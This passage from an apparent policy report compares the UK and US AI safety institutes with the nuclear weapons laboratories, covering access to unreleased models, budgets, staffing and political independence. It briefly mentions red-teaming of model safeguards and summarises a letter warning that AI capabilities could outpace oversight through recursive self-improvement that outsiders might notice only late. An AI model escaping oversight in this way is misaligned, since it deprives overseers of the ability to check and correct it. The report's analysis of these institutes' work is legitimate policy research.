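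If the official was right about the policy, OpenAI had presumably cleared Astra with Washington before British testers received it. The request would then concern only who tests first. But if the American review lasted until the day of release, the British could not evaluate the model before deployment, and customers would already be using it by the time they found any weakness. The institute also could not buy access to Mythos 5.1 as a customer, because Anthropic was not offering the model to anyone in Britain. Open-weight models would have given the institute a rough idea of what Mythos 5.1 could do, but only several months later.

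British officials publicly played down the likely effect, and a government statement on 25 September said that the institute continued "to work closely with the US government" and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The timing was awkward because Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations offering Britain as an "honest broker" on AI. Narayan, by then AI minister and attending cabinet, privately lobbied the US government to reverse its decision. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that he had succeeded, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

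Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon and credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 40 days before the later report, and it is unclear whether the institute has since received that model. Narayan named only one of the models under test, and it came from Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. The best public evidence that access resumed is OpenAI's statement that the institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November.

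On the record, Anthropic announced that only American organisations could have Mythos 5.1, de Zoete acknowledged that he did not have it, and Narayan said that after his conversations the institute would be able to test the latest models. The accounts of the request, the office behind it, the reason for it and its link to Anthropic's decision come from unnamed officials. Politico said only that the company appeared to have complied, and Anthropic declined to comment. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts the September news as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but the other reports name only Mythos 5.1. Trump's spokespeople did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reversal, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). British ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access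 to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

### Could a law replace goodwill?

The European Union has tried to make access a legal duty. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model in two situations. It may do so when the documents it has demanded from a developer don't settle whether the developer is obeying the Act, and when it is investigating systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. The office proceeds as follows:

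1. It may begin with a structured dialogue, in which the developer explains its own testing and safeguards.
2. It sends a formal request for access, with its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline. The request can cover the interface through which software uses the model, and other technical means, including source code.
3. It carries out the evaluation itself or appoints independent experts to do so.
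4. If the developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect in August 2026. That spring, spokesman Thomas Regnier had said the EU would then be able to request access to models if necessary, according to tportal's *Europa opet nije za stolom i zaostaje*.

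The law covers an American company's model once the company places it on the European market, but it exempts earlier research, testing and development. A developer that offers a new model only to selected American organisations, as Mythos 5.1's developer does, can therefore argue that Article 92 does not yet apply. Governments have the most reason to test such a model early.

Europe's experience in 2026 does not suggest that its legal position helped it much. Anthropic denied EU regulators access to Mythos that spring, while OpenAI offered them its latest model, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. The Commission said it had held several meetings with Anthropic about Mythos. InfoCom's *Ευρωβουλευτές ζητούν ευρωπαϊκό σχέδιο απέναντι σε AI hacking κινδύνους* (2026) reports that thirty members of the European Parliament wanted ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity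 agency, to have the model itself, and that one of them, Bart Groothuis, complained that Europe was not at the table. The UK institute, which had no legal power, had already published its results.

The Commission's power over developers under Article 92 was not yet in force, and ENISA did receive Mythos 5 in September, after a three-month delay. But Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* attributes earlier restrictions on Mythos to the US government as well as to Anthropic. The Commission has no equivalent power over the US government.

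Britain has not legislated. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year later, LabourList complained in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that no bill had reached Parliament. *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025) reports that an early plan for the bill would have made the institute an arm's-length body, working at some distance from ministers. Parallel Parliament records that in April 2026 Narayan repeated the view that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. On 23 September, the day before the Politico report, Narayan (2026) told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

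Before its October hearing, Byrne's committee said it would examine whether companies should have to submit models for independent tests before release, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. The simplest law requiring this would forbid a company to sell a model in Britain until the institute had tested it, so the institute would be assured of access to any model a company wanted to launch there.

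A law covering only models sold in Britain would not have forced Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not trying to sell it there. Parliament could go further and order companies with British offices to hand over models that they had not released anywhere. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would find such an order hard to ignore. But a British court would have little to seize and few people to punish if an American company had trained and stored the model in the United States. Ministers could threaten to shut the company out of the British market, but that would also hurt British businesses and hospitals, and the company has much larger markets elsewhere.

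An unwilling company can also obey the law and still give testers very little access. The institute's best work has depended on developers who switched off safeguards and let testers read a model's reasoning. A statute could require both, but the useful kinds of access change with the models, and legislators would have to specify them in advance. A developer acting under compulsion could withhold anything the statute didn't list.

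A legal duty would still be worth having, because it would help most against the kind of pressure that Politico described. The White House reportedly made a request, and a company with only a voluntary agreement had no legal obligation to cite in reply. A company under a legal duty could have answered that British or European law left it no choice. If the US government turned the request into an order under its export-control laws, the company would have to break one country's law or the other's, and it would almost certainly obey the country where it keeps its computers and most of its staff. But the duty would force the US government to act openly and formally, which it might not always want to do to an ally.

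### Britain's exclusion from the bomb

The United States had cut Britain off from a technology before. British scientists worked at Los Alamos during the Second World War, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a secret memorandum that full nuclear collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat. Like the memoranda on AI, the agreement only recorded an intention, and Congress had not approved it. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the government from sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain.

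In January 1947 Clement Attlee and a small group of ministers decided that Britain would build its own bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the project, so it started with much of the knowledge gained there. Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in the megaton range in November 1957.

The following summer Congress amended the Act so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons. Only Britain met that condition. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, nearly 12 years after the Act ended their cooperation. Their weapons laboratories have exchanged information under the agreement ever since.

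The British weapons programme also gave the government its own arms control experts, who had built and tested bombs and could judge whether an American claim was sound. Penney was one of the Western experts in Geneva in the summer of 1958, and Britain negotiated and signed the 1963 treaty alongside the two superpowers.

This history seems to be an argument for Britain training its own frontier model. Narayan argued in his October speech that the country needed to develop more of its own technology, and the government says it is investing £1.6 billion in British AI firms and hardware. Britain's independent nuclear capability helped bring the Americans back to cooperation in 1958, though the Soviet launch of Sputnik had also made them keener to pool scientific work with allies.

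But a late bomb was still useful to Britain, because an atomic bomb that worked in 1952 remained a formidable weapon for years. The first test came nearly six years after Attlee's decision. If a British frontier model took that long to catch up with the models of 2026, it would be of little use in judging the models of 2032. Britain would also start from a worse position, because Penney had helped to design the first bombs, while the institute's staff who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind know systems that those companies have since replaced.

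Ownership is also different from 1946, in a way that helps Britain. The US government had a monopoly on American bombs and could end cooperation by itself. Several companies now make frontier models, and they want British customers, British staff and a second opinion on whether their models are safe. Washington can override those interests, as it did for several weeks in June, but doing so costs its own companies money. Commercial pressure and British diplomacy probably help to explain why this dispute ended in weeks, while the nuclear one lasted 12 years.

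Britain can offer its skill at testing, so it would not have to build a model before securing a counterpart to the 1958 agreement. The two governments could agree in writing that American agencies may examine a new model first, and that the UK institute will receive it a fixed number of days before release, with the safeguards off. Narayan's arrangement has no such published terms. The 1958 agreement did not make Britain independent. In March 2026, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *MPs and Lords call for more clarity on Government's plan* still drew attention to the scale of Britain's dependence on the United States, including in nuclear matters. But the agreement did give British weapons scientists a right to information that no official in Washington could withdraw with a quiet request.

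## How do the institutes compare with the laboratories in people and money?

Even with a guaranteed right to test new models, an AI safety institute would need people to do the testing and money to pay for it. The weapons laboratories have vastly more of both:

| Body | Annual budget | Total staff | Technical staff | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $5.28 billion | 16,487 | about 2,400 with doctorates (estimate) | US fiscal year 2025 |
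| Livermore | $3.71 billion | 9,340 | – | US fiscal year 2025 |
| UK institute | £66 million (about $89 million) | – | over 100 | budget 2025–26, staff July 2026 |
| US centre | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | about 30 (estimate) | – | 2026 |

The budgets and staff totals for the laboratories come from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *2025 Economic Impact on New Mexico* and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab at a Glance* (2025). Both totals leave out contractors, and Livermore's includes more than 1,200 students and interns who worked there at some point in the year. Neither total separates scientists from other staff. The best clue to the number of scientists is in Los Alamos's *About the Lab*, which says that 18 per cent of staff have doctorates. That undated page gives a smaller workforce of about 13,200, not counting guards and contractors, so nearly 2,400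 people have doctorates.

The UK institute has over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026), the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in all, but probably meant the technical staff.

The estimate for the US centre is the least certain figure in the table. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK institute has more than three times the centre's staff. If that ratio is based on the UK institute's hundred or so technical staff, the centre has about 30 people.

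### One-eighth or one-sixth?

Journalists also disagree about the US centre's budget. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. In July, Transformer had put it at about $15 million and said the UK institute had almost six times as much. Transformer counted the $10 million that Congress appropriates plus half of a $10 million loan, which the centre receives over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology.

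The two articles also seem to use different British figures. DSIT (2025), in its research budget plans, allotted the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the four years after that. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate:

- £60 million is about $80 million, eight times the US centre's $10 million.
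- £66 million is about $89 million, 5.9 times its $15 million.

Each ratio is therefore correct for what it measures, but the $10 million is the better guide to what the US centre can sustain, because the loan runs out. Los Alamos spends more than $10 million a day. Bills in Congress would raise the centre's funding, but none would bring it anywhere near a laboratory's.

### Britain's extra £120 million

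DSIT described its plan as maintaining current operations, but £60 million is 9 per cent less than £66 million even before inflation. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the institute, equal to half the £240 million planned for the four years to March 2030.

It is unclear how long the £120 million has to last. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period, although it promises another body, the AI Economics Institute, £23 million "over the next three years". Professional Security (2026) reports the £120 million from the Budget itself, also without a period.

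If the government spends the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year, and the US centre's $10 million will be about one-thirteenth of that. If it spends everything in one year, the institute's budget will be £180 million that year and then fall back to £60 million. A single large sum is useful for buying computing time, but it's a poor basis for hiring long-term staff.

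Some of the increase will probably be spent on computing in either case. The institute warned in July that cheap tests can underestimate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

The Budget also funded new bodies to work on related problems. A National Agentic Security Unit will get £40 million to investigate incidents in which AI agents act out of control, and an AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million to apply AI to detecting biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

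### What the laboratories spend it on

In 2025 Los Alamos had about 60 times the UK institute's budget, and Livermore had about 42 times. These ratios overstate the difference for arms control, because most of the laboratories' money pays for weapons and the plant to make and study them. Los Alamos designs weapons and makes components for them. It has 13 nuclear facilities, and replacing its whole plant would cost $39.1 billion. Replacing Livermore's plant, which includes the world's highest-energy laser, would cost $37.9 billion.

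The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026) lists $271 million for Livermore's work on a single warhead, the W87-1, in fiscal year 2025, about three times the UK institute's entire budget. Nuclear weapons account for 86 per cent of the roughly $7 billion that the government has requested for Los Alamos for fiscal year 2027, according to *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request*, a chart by the advocacy group Nuclear Watch New Mexico.

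An institute that tests models doesn't need a plutonium plant, and it can borrow its most expensive equipment. The AI Security Institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, far more than it could buy for itself.

It is fairer to compare the institutes with the part of a laboratory that works on limiting weapons. Livermore received $267 million for nonproliferation and counterterrorism in fiscal year 2025, 7 per cent of its funding. That is only three times the UK institute's budget, and it also covers much work unrelated to test limits. If the extra £120 million raises the UK institute's budget to £100 million a year, the institute will have half as much as this part of Livermore. The US centre has about 4 to 6 per cent as much, depending on whether one counts the loan.

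The UK institute is bigger than the US centre, but it is harder to say what difference this makes. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre, though the centre may have found some that the companies did not mention. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and DSIT says the UK institute has tested more than 30 models, but these counts are weak evidence because some evaluations may be far more thorough than others.

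### How many people advised on test limits?

Only a tiny fraction of the laboratories' staff advised on test limits. Brown and Mark were among the advisers in Geneva in 1958, and two directors argued against Carter's ban in 1978. Three people at Livermore wrote the 1987 report on reliability, Kidder disputed it by himself, and three directors testified in 1999.

These are only the people whose names are recorded. Others did calculations for them, drafted their papers and went to Geneva as technical support, so dozens of people may have been working on a test limit at any time. The UK institute already has that many people, and the US centre may too.

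But the laboratories' advisers were useful partly because they could consult thousands of colleagues who did other work. When Miller and his colleagues at Livermore wrote about problems in 15 warheads, they could draw on the test data, the inspectors who had found the corrosion and the engineers who had tried to rebuild the W68. An AI safety institute could assemble an advisory team as good as theirs, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google employ most of the people that team would need to consult.

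Detecting nuclear tests took far more people and money than giving advice. Project Vela's funding for fiscal years 1960 and 1961 totalled $51.4 million. Prices have risen more than tenfold since then, so that would be over $250 million a year today, about three times the UK institute's budget. An institute that had to develop a new way of detecting hidden computing centres or secret training runs might need a programme on that scale, though it could leave much of the work to others, as the laboratories did.

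### Hiring people whom companies also want

Most people at Los Alamos work for a private contractor, Triad National Security, and are not civil servants. AI safety institutes are part of government and largely recruit the way the rest of government does. According to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*, the UK institute advertised in January 2024 for research engineers, research scientists and heads of its testing teams through Civil Service Jobs, the government's ordinary recruitment site. DSIT has since set up a separate operation to bring leading AI specialists into government.

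The budgets limit what the institutes can pay their staff. If the US centre has 30 people, its $10 million comes to about $330,000 each, which has to cover salaries, computing, offices and travel. The UK institute has up to £660,000 for each member of its technical staff, but that money also pays for other employees, computing and research grants. Frontier AI companies can offer their best researchers more than either institute could, often with shares as well.

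Some people join the institutes anyway. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard, chose the UK institute over a technology job in San Francisco and now leads its red team, which tries to get past models' safeguards. Paul Christiano, the US centre's head of AI safety, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The chance to run a team at 25 and test several companies' unreleased models may attract young researchers. An institute can recruit a hundred people this way but would probably struggle to recruit a thousand.

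Weapons designers also had fewer employers to choose from. Anyone who wanted to design American nuclear weapons had to work at Los Alamos or Livermore, while an AI tester can leave an institute for an AI company and do similar work for more money. Testers who expect to move have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they test.

### Who stays

Neither institute has published a rate of staff turnover, but their leaders have changed often. The US centre hired a director in April 2026 who left within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The Associated Press reports other departures. At the UK institute, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025, and a year later Henry de Zoete had the job.

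The laboratories have had to replace a lot of people too. A Los Alamos official told state legislators that much of the laboratory's workforce had retired over the decade to 2025 (Mencinger, 2025, *Los Alamos National Laboratory says it's planning another hiring blitz in FY2026*). About 70 per cent of Livermore's staff have been there ten years or less (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026), but more than 2,600 have been there longer and can teach the others. In January 2025 more than 80 Livermore researchers completed a nine-month course on explosives and similar materials. The UK institute's entire technical staff is only slightly larger than that group, and nobody at the institute has been there more than about three years.

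Long service matters much more in a negotiation than in testing models, where knowledge of the 2023 models is of little use in 2026. The United States took 16 years to ratify the 150-kiloton limit. Someone who had worked on it throughout would have known which proposals the Soviet side had already refused and why. An institute whose staff left every two or three years would have to reconstruct that history from files.

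### What a few hundred people could do

The UK institute spends about £660,000 a year for each member of its technical staff, counting grants, computing and everyone else's pay. At that rate, £100 million would support a technical staff of about 150, and 300 would need close to £200 million. A government could easily afford that, but the institute would not have that much even if it spent the whole £120 million in one year. The five tasks would make very different demands on such a staff.

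Advising on the cost of a limit would take the fewest people. Twenty good researchers could do most of it with access to the companies' training records, but without those records, 200 would not do it much better. Hiring more testers would not give an institute inside knowledge of how to train a frontier model. For that it would need the companies' cooperation or more computing power than any of these budgets could buy.

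A few hundred people could develop tests for a limit on what models can do, since the UK institute already does similar work with about a hundred. But they would need a lot of outside help to check compliance with a limit on computing power.

Assurance would occupy most of the staff because it would never be finished. The institute would have to test each important new model from its own country and from rival countries, repeat old tests as methods improved, and have someone check the results. The laboratories review each other's weapons, but an institute of 300 people would be too small to split into two rival teams. Two allied institutes could review each other's work if both had access to the same models.

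Negotiations need only a small delegation, but they can last for years and require the people who know the tests best. An institute with 300 technical staff could send ten of them abroad with little disruption to its work, but if the US centre sent ten, about a third of its staff would have to stop testing models.

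## How far do the institutes' mandate and influence depend on the government of the day?

Five presidents held office between the signing of the 150-kiloton test limit in 1974 and its ratification in 1990, and Los Alamos and Livermore advised all of them. An AI safety institute that worked on an agreement for that long would have to survive several changes of government. Neither the US centre nor the UK institute has a law of its own to protect it. A president or prime minister can rename the institute, change its duties, replace its director or ignore its findings. All of this has happened to the US centre since January 2025, while the UK institute has kept its position in government under three prime ministers and gained influence.

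### The American centre since January 2025

Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department much of the government's work on testing AI, and the department set up the US AI Safety Institute to do it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, which a president can do without anyone's consent. After that, the institute continued to exist because the Commerce Department chose to keep it.

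In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that this moved the emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. She links it to a wider effort to loosen federal oversight, which included an executive order asking developers to submit new models for voluntary review.

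The centre was renamed, but its daily work changed less. In July 2026, two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under Biden. Its work includes assessing Chinese models, which suits an administration that wants to stay ahead of China.

The centre's leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. If they were right, it sets a bad precedent for any institute that needs inside knowledge. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a president who rules out people from one of them excludes a good share of those who know how it is done.

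Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

The centre was also becoming less visible. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. At least one still appeared, a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that the centre and the UK institute published in July. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that had done much worse than the best American ones, so the results were unlikely to embarrass officials in Washington. In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped.

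### The decision on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Officials had to judge whether the models were dangerous enough to restrict, and whether restricting them was worth the cost to an American company. No other American decision on AI has raised questions so similar to those that presidents used to ask the weapons laboratories.

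The centre had evidence to offer. According to Transformer, its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. The Commerce Department, to which the centre belongs, formally took the decision. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a "war of influence" among people with access to the president, including David Sacks, his former AI adviser, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders.

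Fall was not among the seven officials Politico named as taking part in the first discussions, but he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on reopening access. Transformer concludes that the centre's tests had little influence on any of this, and that the centre was just as marginal when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

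These accounts of private meetings may be incomplete, since a test result could have reached Bessent or Wiles in somebody else's briefing. Still, nobody seems to have needed the centre's support to win in June 2026. Eisenhower's officials fought each other just as hard over the test ban, and some had interests of their own, but each side needed a bomb expert to support it.

Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre, but no law obliged Eisenhower to listen to Edward Teller either. A more likely reason for the centre's limited influence is that officials could ask Anthropic, which knew its own models better than the centre did. In 1957, by contrast, nearly everyone who understood American bombs worked for the government or its contractors.

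### Closer to the president

In the autumn the centre took its present name, CAISSI. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to also report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026).

Trump was meanwhile setting up a new body above it, the "Super Intelligence Force". He announced it on 4 October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also a member. Trump said it would keep the United States dominant in AI.

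The White House has since said that the president formally established the force and asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to report on the risks of AI. The centre would have been an obvious choice to write the report, since it has tested more unreleased models than any other part of the government. The council may still ask the centre for evidence.

There is a good case for moving the centre closer to the president. Supporters told the Associated Press that the move could bring more prominence and perhaps more money, and the centre is short of both. Being in the Commerce Department gave it some distance from politics in June, but the people making the decision took little notice of the centre.

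Under Eisenhower, Hans Bethe's arguments for a test ban carried weight partly because James Killian, who led the White House's science advisers, worked for the president and could present them to him in person.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues more broadly that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, which the executive can decide in secret and at its own discretion, and is giving less attention to privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. He cites the appointments of Clayton and Michael as evidence.

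The fear of interference is reasonable, although the centre's formal independence had already failed to protect its reports in June.

Secrecy is a smaller problem, because the weapons laboratories were far more secretive and still had authority. Members of Congress could question the laboratories' directors in closed sessions. Secrecy is more damaging when it keeps the evidence from Congress as well as the public.

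Advisers so close to a president may not be able to keep giving him unwelcome answers. Richard Garwin was a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee when he testified in Congress against a supersonic airliner that Richard Nixon wanted. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973. Garwin still had his job at IBM, but most of the centre's staff have no second employer.

This dependence on the government of the day matters a great deal for an agreement that needs the Senate's consent. Norris Bradbury's support for the 1963 treaty was useful to Kennedy because senators knew that a laboratory director could oppose it, as John Foster of Livermore largely did. Senators who oppose a future AI treaty will give little weight to an endorsement from a director whom the president can remove within a week. If the president opposes the treaty, senators may never hear that the institute's testers think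 a limit could work.

The administration has also not made clear what work it wants the centre to do. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have been promoting independent evaluation firms, but they can limit those firms' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays in such a system. An agreement with a foreign rival would give government testing a role, since the rival is unlikely to trust evaluators paid by American companies.

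### Britain drops "safety"

Rishi Sunak's government gave the UK institute a wide remit. The government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised research on every risk, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, narrowed the mandate on 14 February 2025, when he announced at the Munich Security Conference that the body would become the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

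Kyle defended the change in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* by saying the institute's staff were scientists and should not act as politicians. He also said its work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with dropping a subject from its remit unless the institute had done little work on it.

The institute's mandate still included loss of control. Kyle, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the government could not ignore possible risks from the models themselves as well as from the people who misuse them. According to a written statement to the UK Parliament, the institute would also take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

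The narrower remit probably makes the institute a better candidate for the laboratories' role. Governments are much more likely to negotiate limits on AI help with weapons or cyberattacks than limits on bias, and people with opposite views on free speech can accept the same cyber test. The change also suited the Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's order less than four weeks earlier, although this doesn't prove that Kyle made it for that reason. The US government removed "safety" from its own institute's name that June.

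### Three prime ministers

Keir Starmer kept the institute after Sunak's party lost power in July 2024, even though Sunak had made it a personal project, and drew it closer to his own office. In August 2025 Starmer made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, his AI adviser. She was to split her time between Downing Street and the institute and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

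Critics of the American arrangement worry about this kind of closeness. But the British government announced its arrangement and named the person and her superiors, while the public knows about the White House arrangement only from two anonymous former officials. Transformer cites Leung's position as one reason the UK institute appears to have more influence across government than its American counterpart. The UK institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work.

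Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham and his team. The week he took office, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote about the challenge of balancing his domestic priorities with a more dangerous world. By September he had given the AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table, and he told the Commons that this had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI in government (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*).

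The institute's relations with Parliament are weaker. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting, though a busy office and the summer holidays may fully explain the delay. A weapons laboratory that kept a congressional committee waiting would have risked its budget, but this committee does not control the institute's budget. Ministers do, and the institute has concentrated on them. In October, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

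### The letter of 29 November

The clearest sign of the institute's standing is a four-page letter to Burnham from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026). Their argument runs as follows:

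1. AI companies are using their models to build the next ones, and the models' share of the work is growing fast. In August Claude did most of the work on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. An average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.
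2. This could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027. It could also lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more powerful one without human involvement, and that system develops the next.
3. Partial automation is dangerous too. If models produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other models to check them, and any errors they miss could carry over into later generations.
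4. Outsiders may find out late. Companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Signs of self-improvement may appear only after it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.
5. Present safety techniques have "significant limitations", and there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

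De Zoete and Burnikell's main conclusion was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained "highly uncertain" about it, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They did not claim to know when progress would accelerate or by how much. It could be slowed by shortages of computing power and new training data, or by the models' poor grasp of ambiguous results. Anthropic had not yet recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

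They also acknowledged that many of the figures were the companies' own estimates. This is a serious weakness, because the first step of the argument depends on those figures. The institute can measure how well Claude attacks a simulated network, but only Anthropic can see how much of Anthropic's research Claude does. Eisenhower had a similar problem with clean bombs. The companies' interest is harder to judge in this case, because rapid automation impresses investors but also gives governments a reason to intervene.

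Burnham used the letter immediately. On Monday 30 November he quoted its conclusion to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other Commons committees, and had the institute publish it that afternoon. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four principles he wants governments to accept:

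- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The letter probably didn't change Burnham's mind by itself. He had called Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter was dated, and his office says he had been talking to the institute in the preceding days. A cyberattack had also forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and Burnham thought AI tools had played a part. He told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since July.

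But when he wanted to warn Parliament, he relied on the institute's judgement and quoted it almost word for word. Officials and senators used the weapons laboratories in the same way, but no American president has yet done so with the US centre.

So far the letter has had more effect on what the government talks about than on what companies must do. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and to work with the institute on new voluntary standards. The one bill he promised to pass covers the cyber security of essential services, data centres and IT providers, and does not regulate the training of frontier models. The institute's advice was also useful to him. It has not yet had to tell a prime minister in public that a policy he has staked his reputation on won't work. Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel in effect told Carter this in 1978, though in private.

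The two institutes work together and have tested some of the same models, so their evidence can't explain much of the difference in their influence. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham with Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A head of government who believes this has little reason to consult an institute that advises on limits for AI.

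### What protected the laboratories

Agnew and Batzel opposed a treaty that Carter wanted, and nine years later Batzel was still running Livermore. Several things made that possible.

The first protection was that the University of California employed the directors, so a president who wanted to remove one had to deal with the university. The contracts to run the laboratories also last longer than most governments, and Livermore's present one runs well into the next president's term. But the government can choose a new contractor when a contract ends.

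Congress has also written some of the laboratories' duties into law. Under a 2002 law, the secretaries of energy and defense must pass the directors' yearly reports on the weapons to the president unchanged, and the president must send them on to Congress. He can add comments, but he can't legally withhold a report he dislikes. By contrast, the administration needed no change in the law to stop the US centre's reports.

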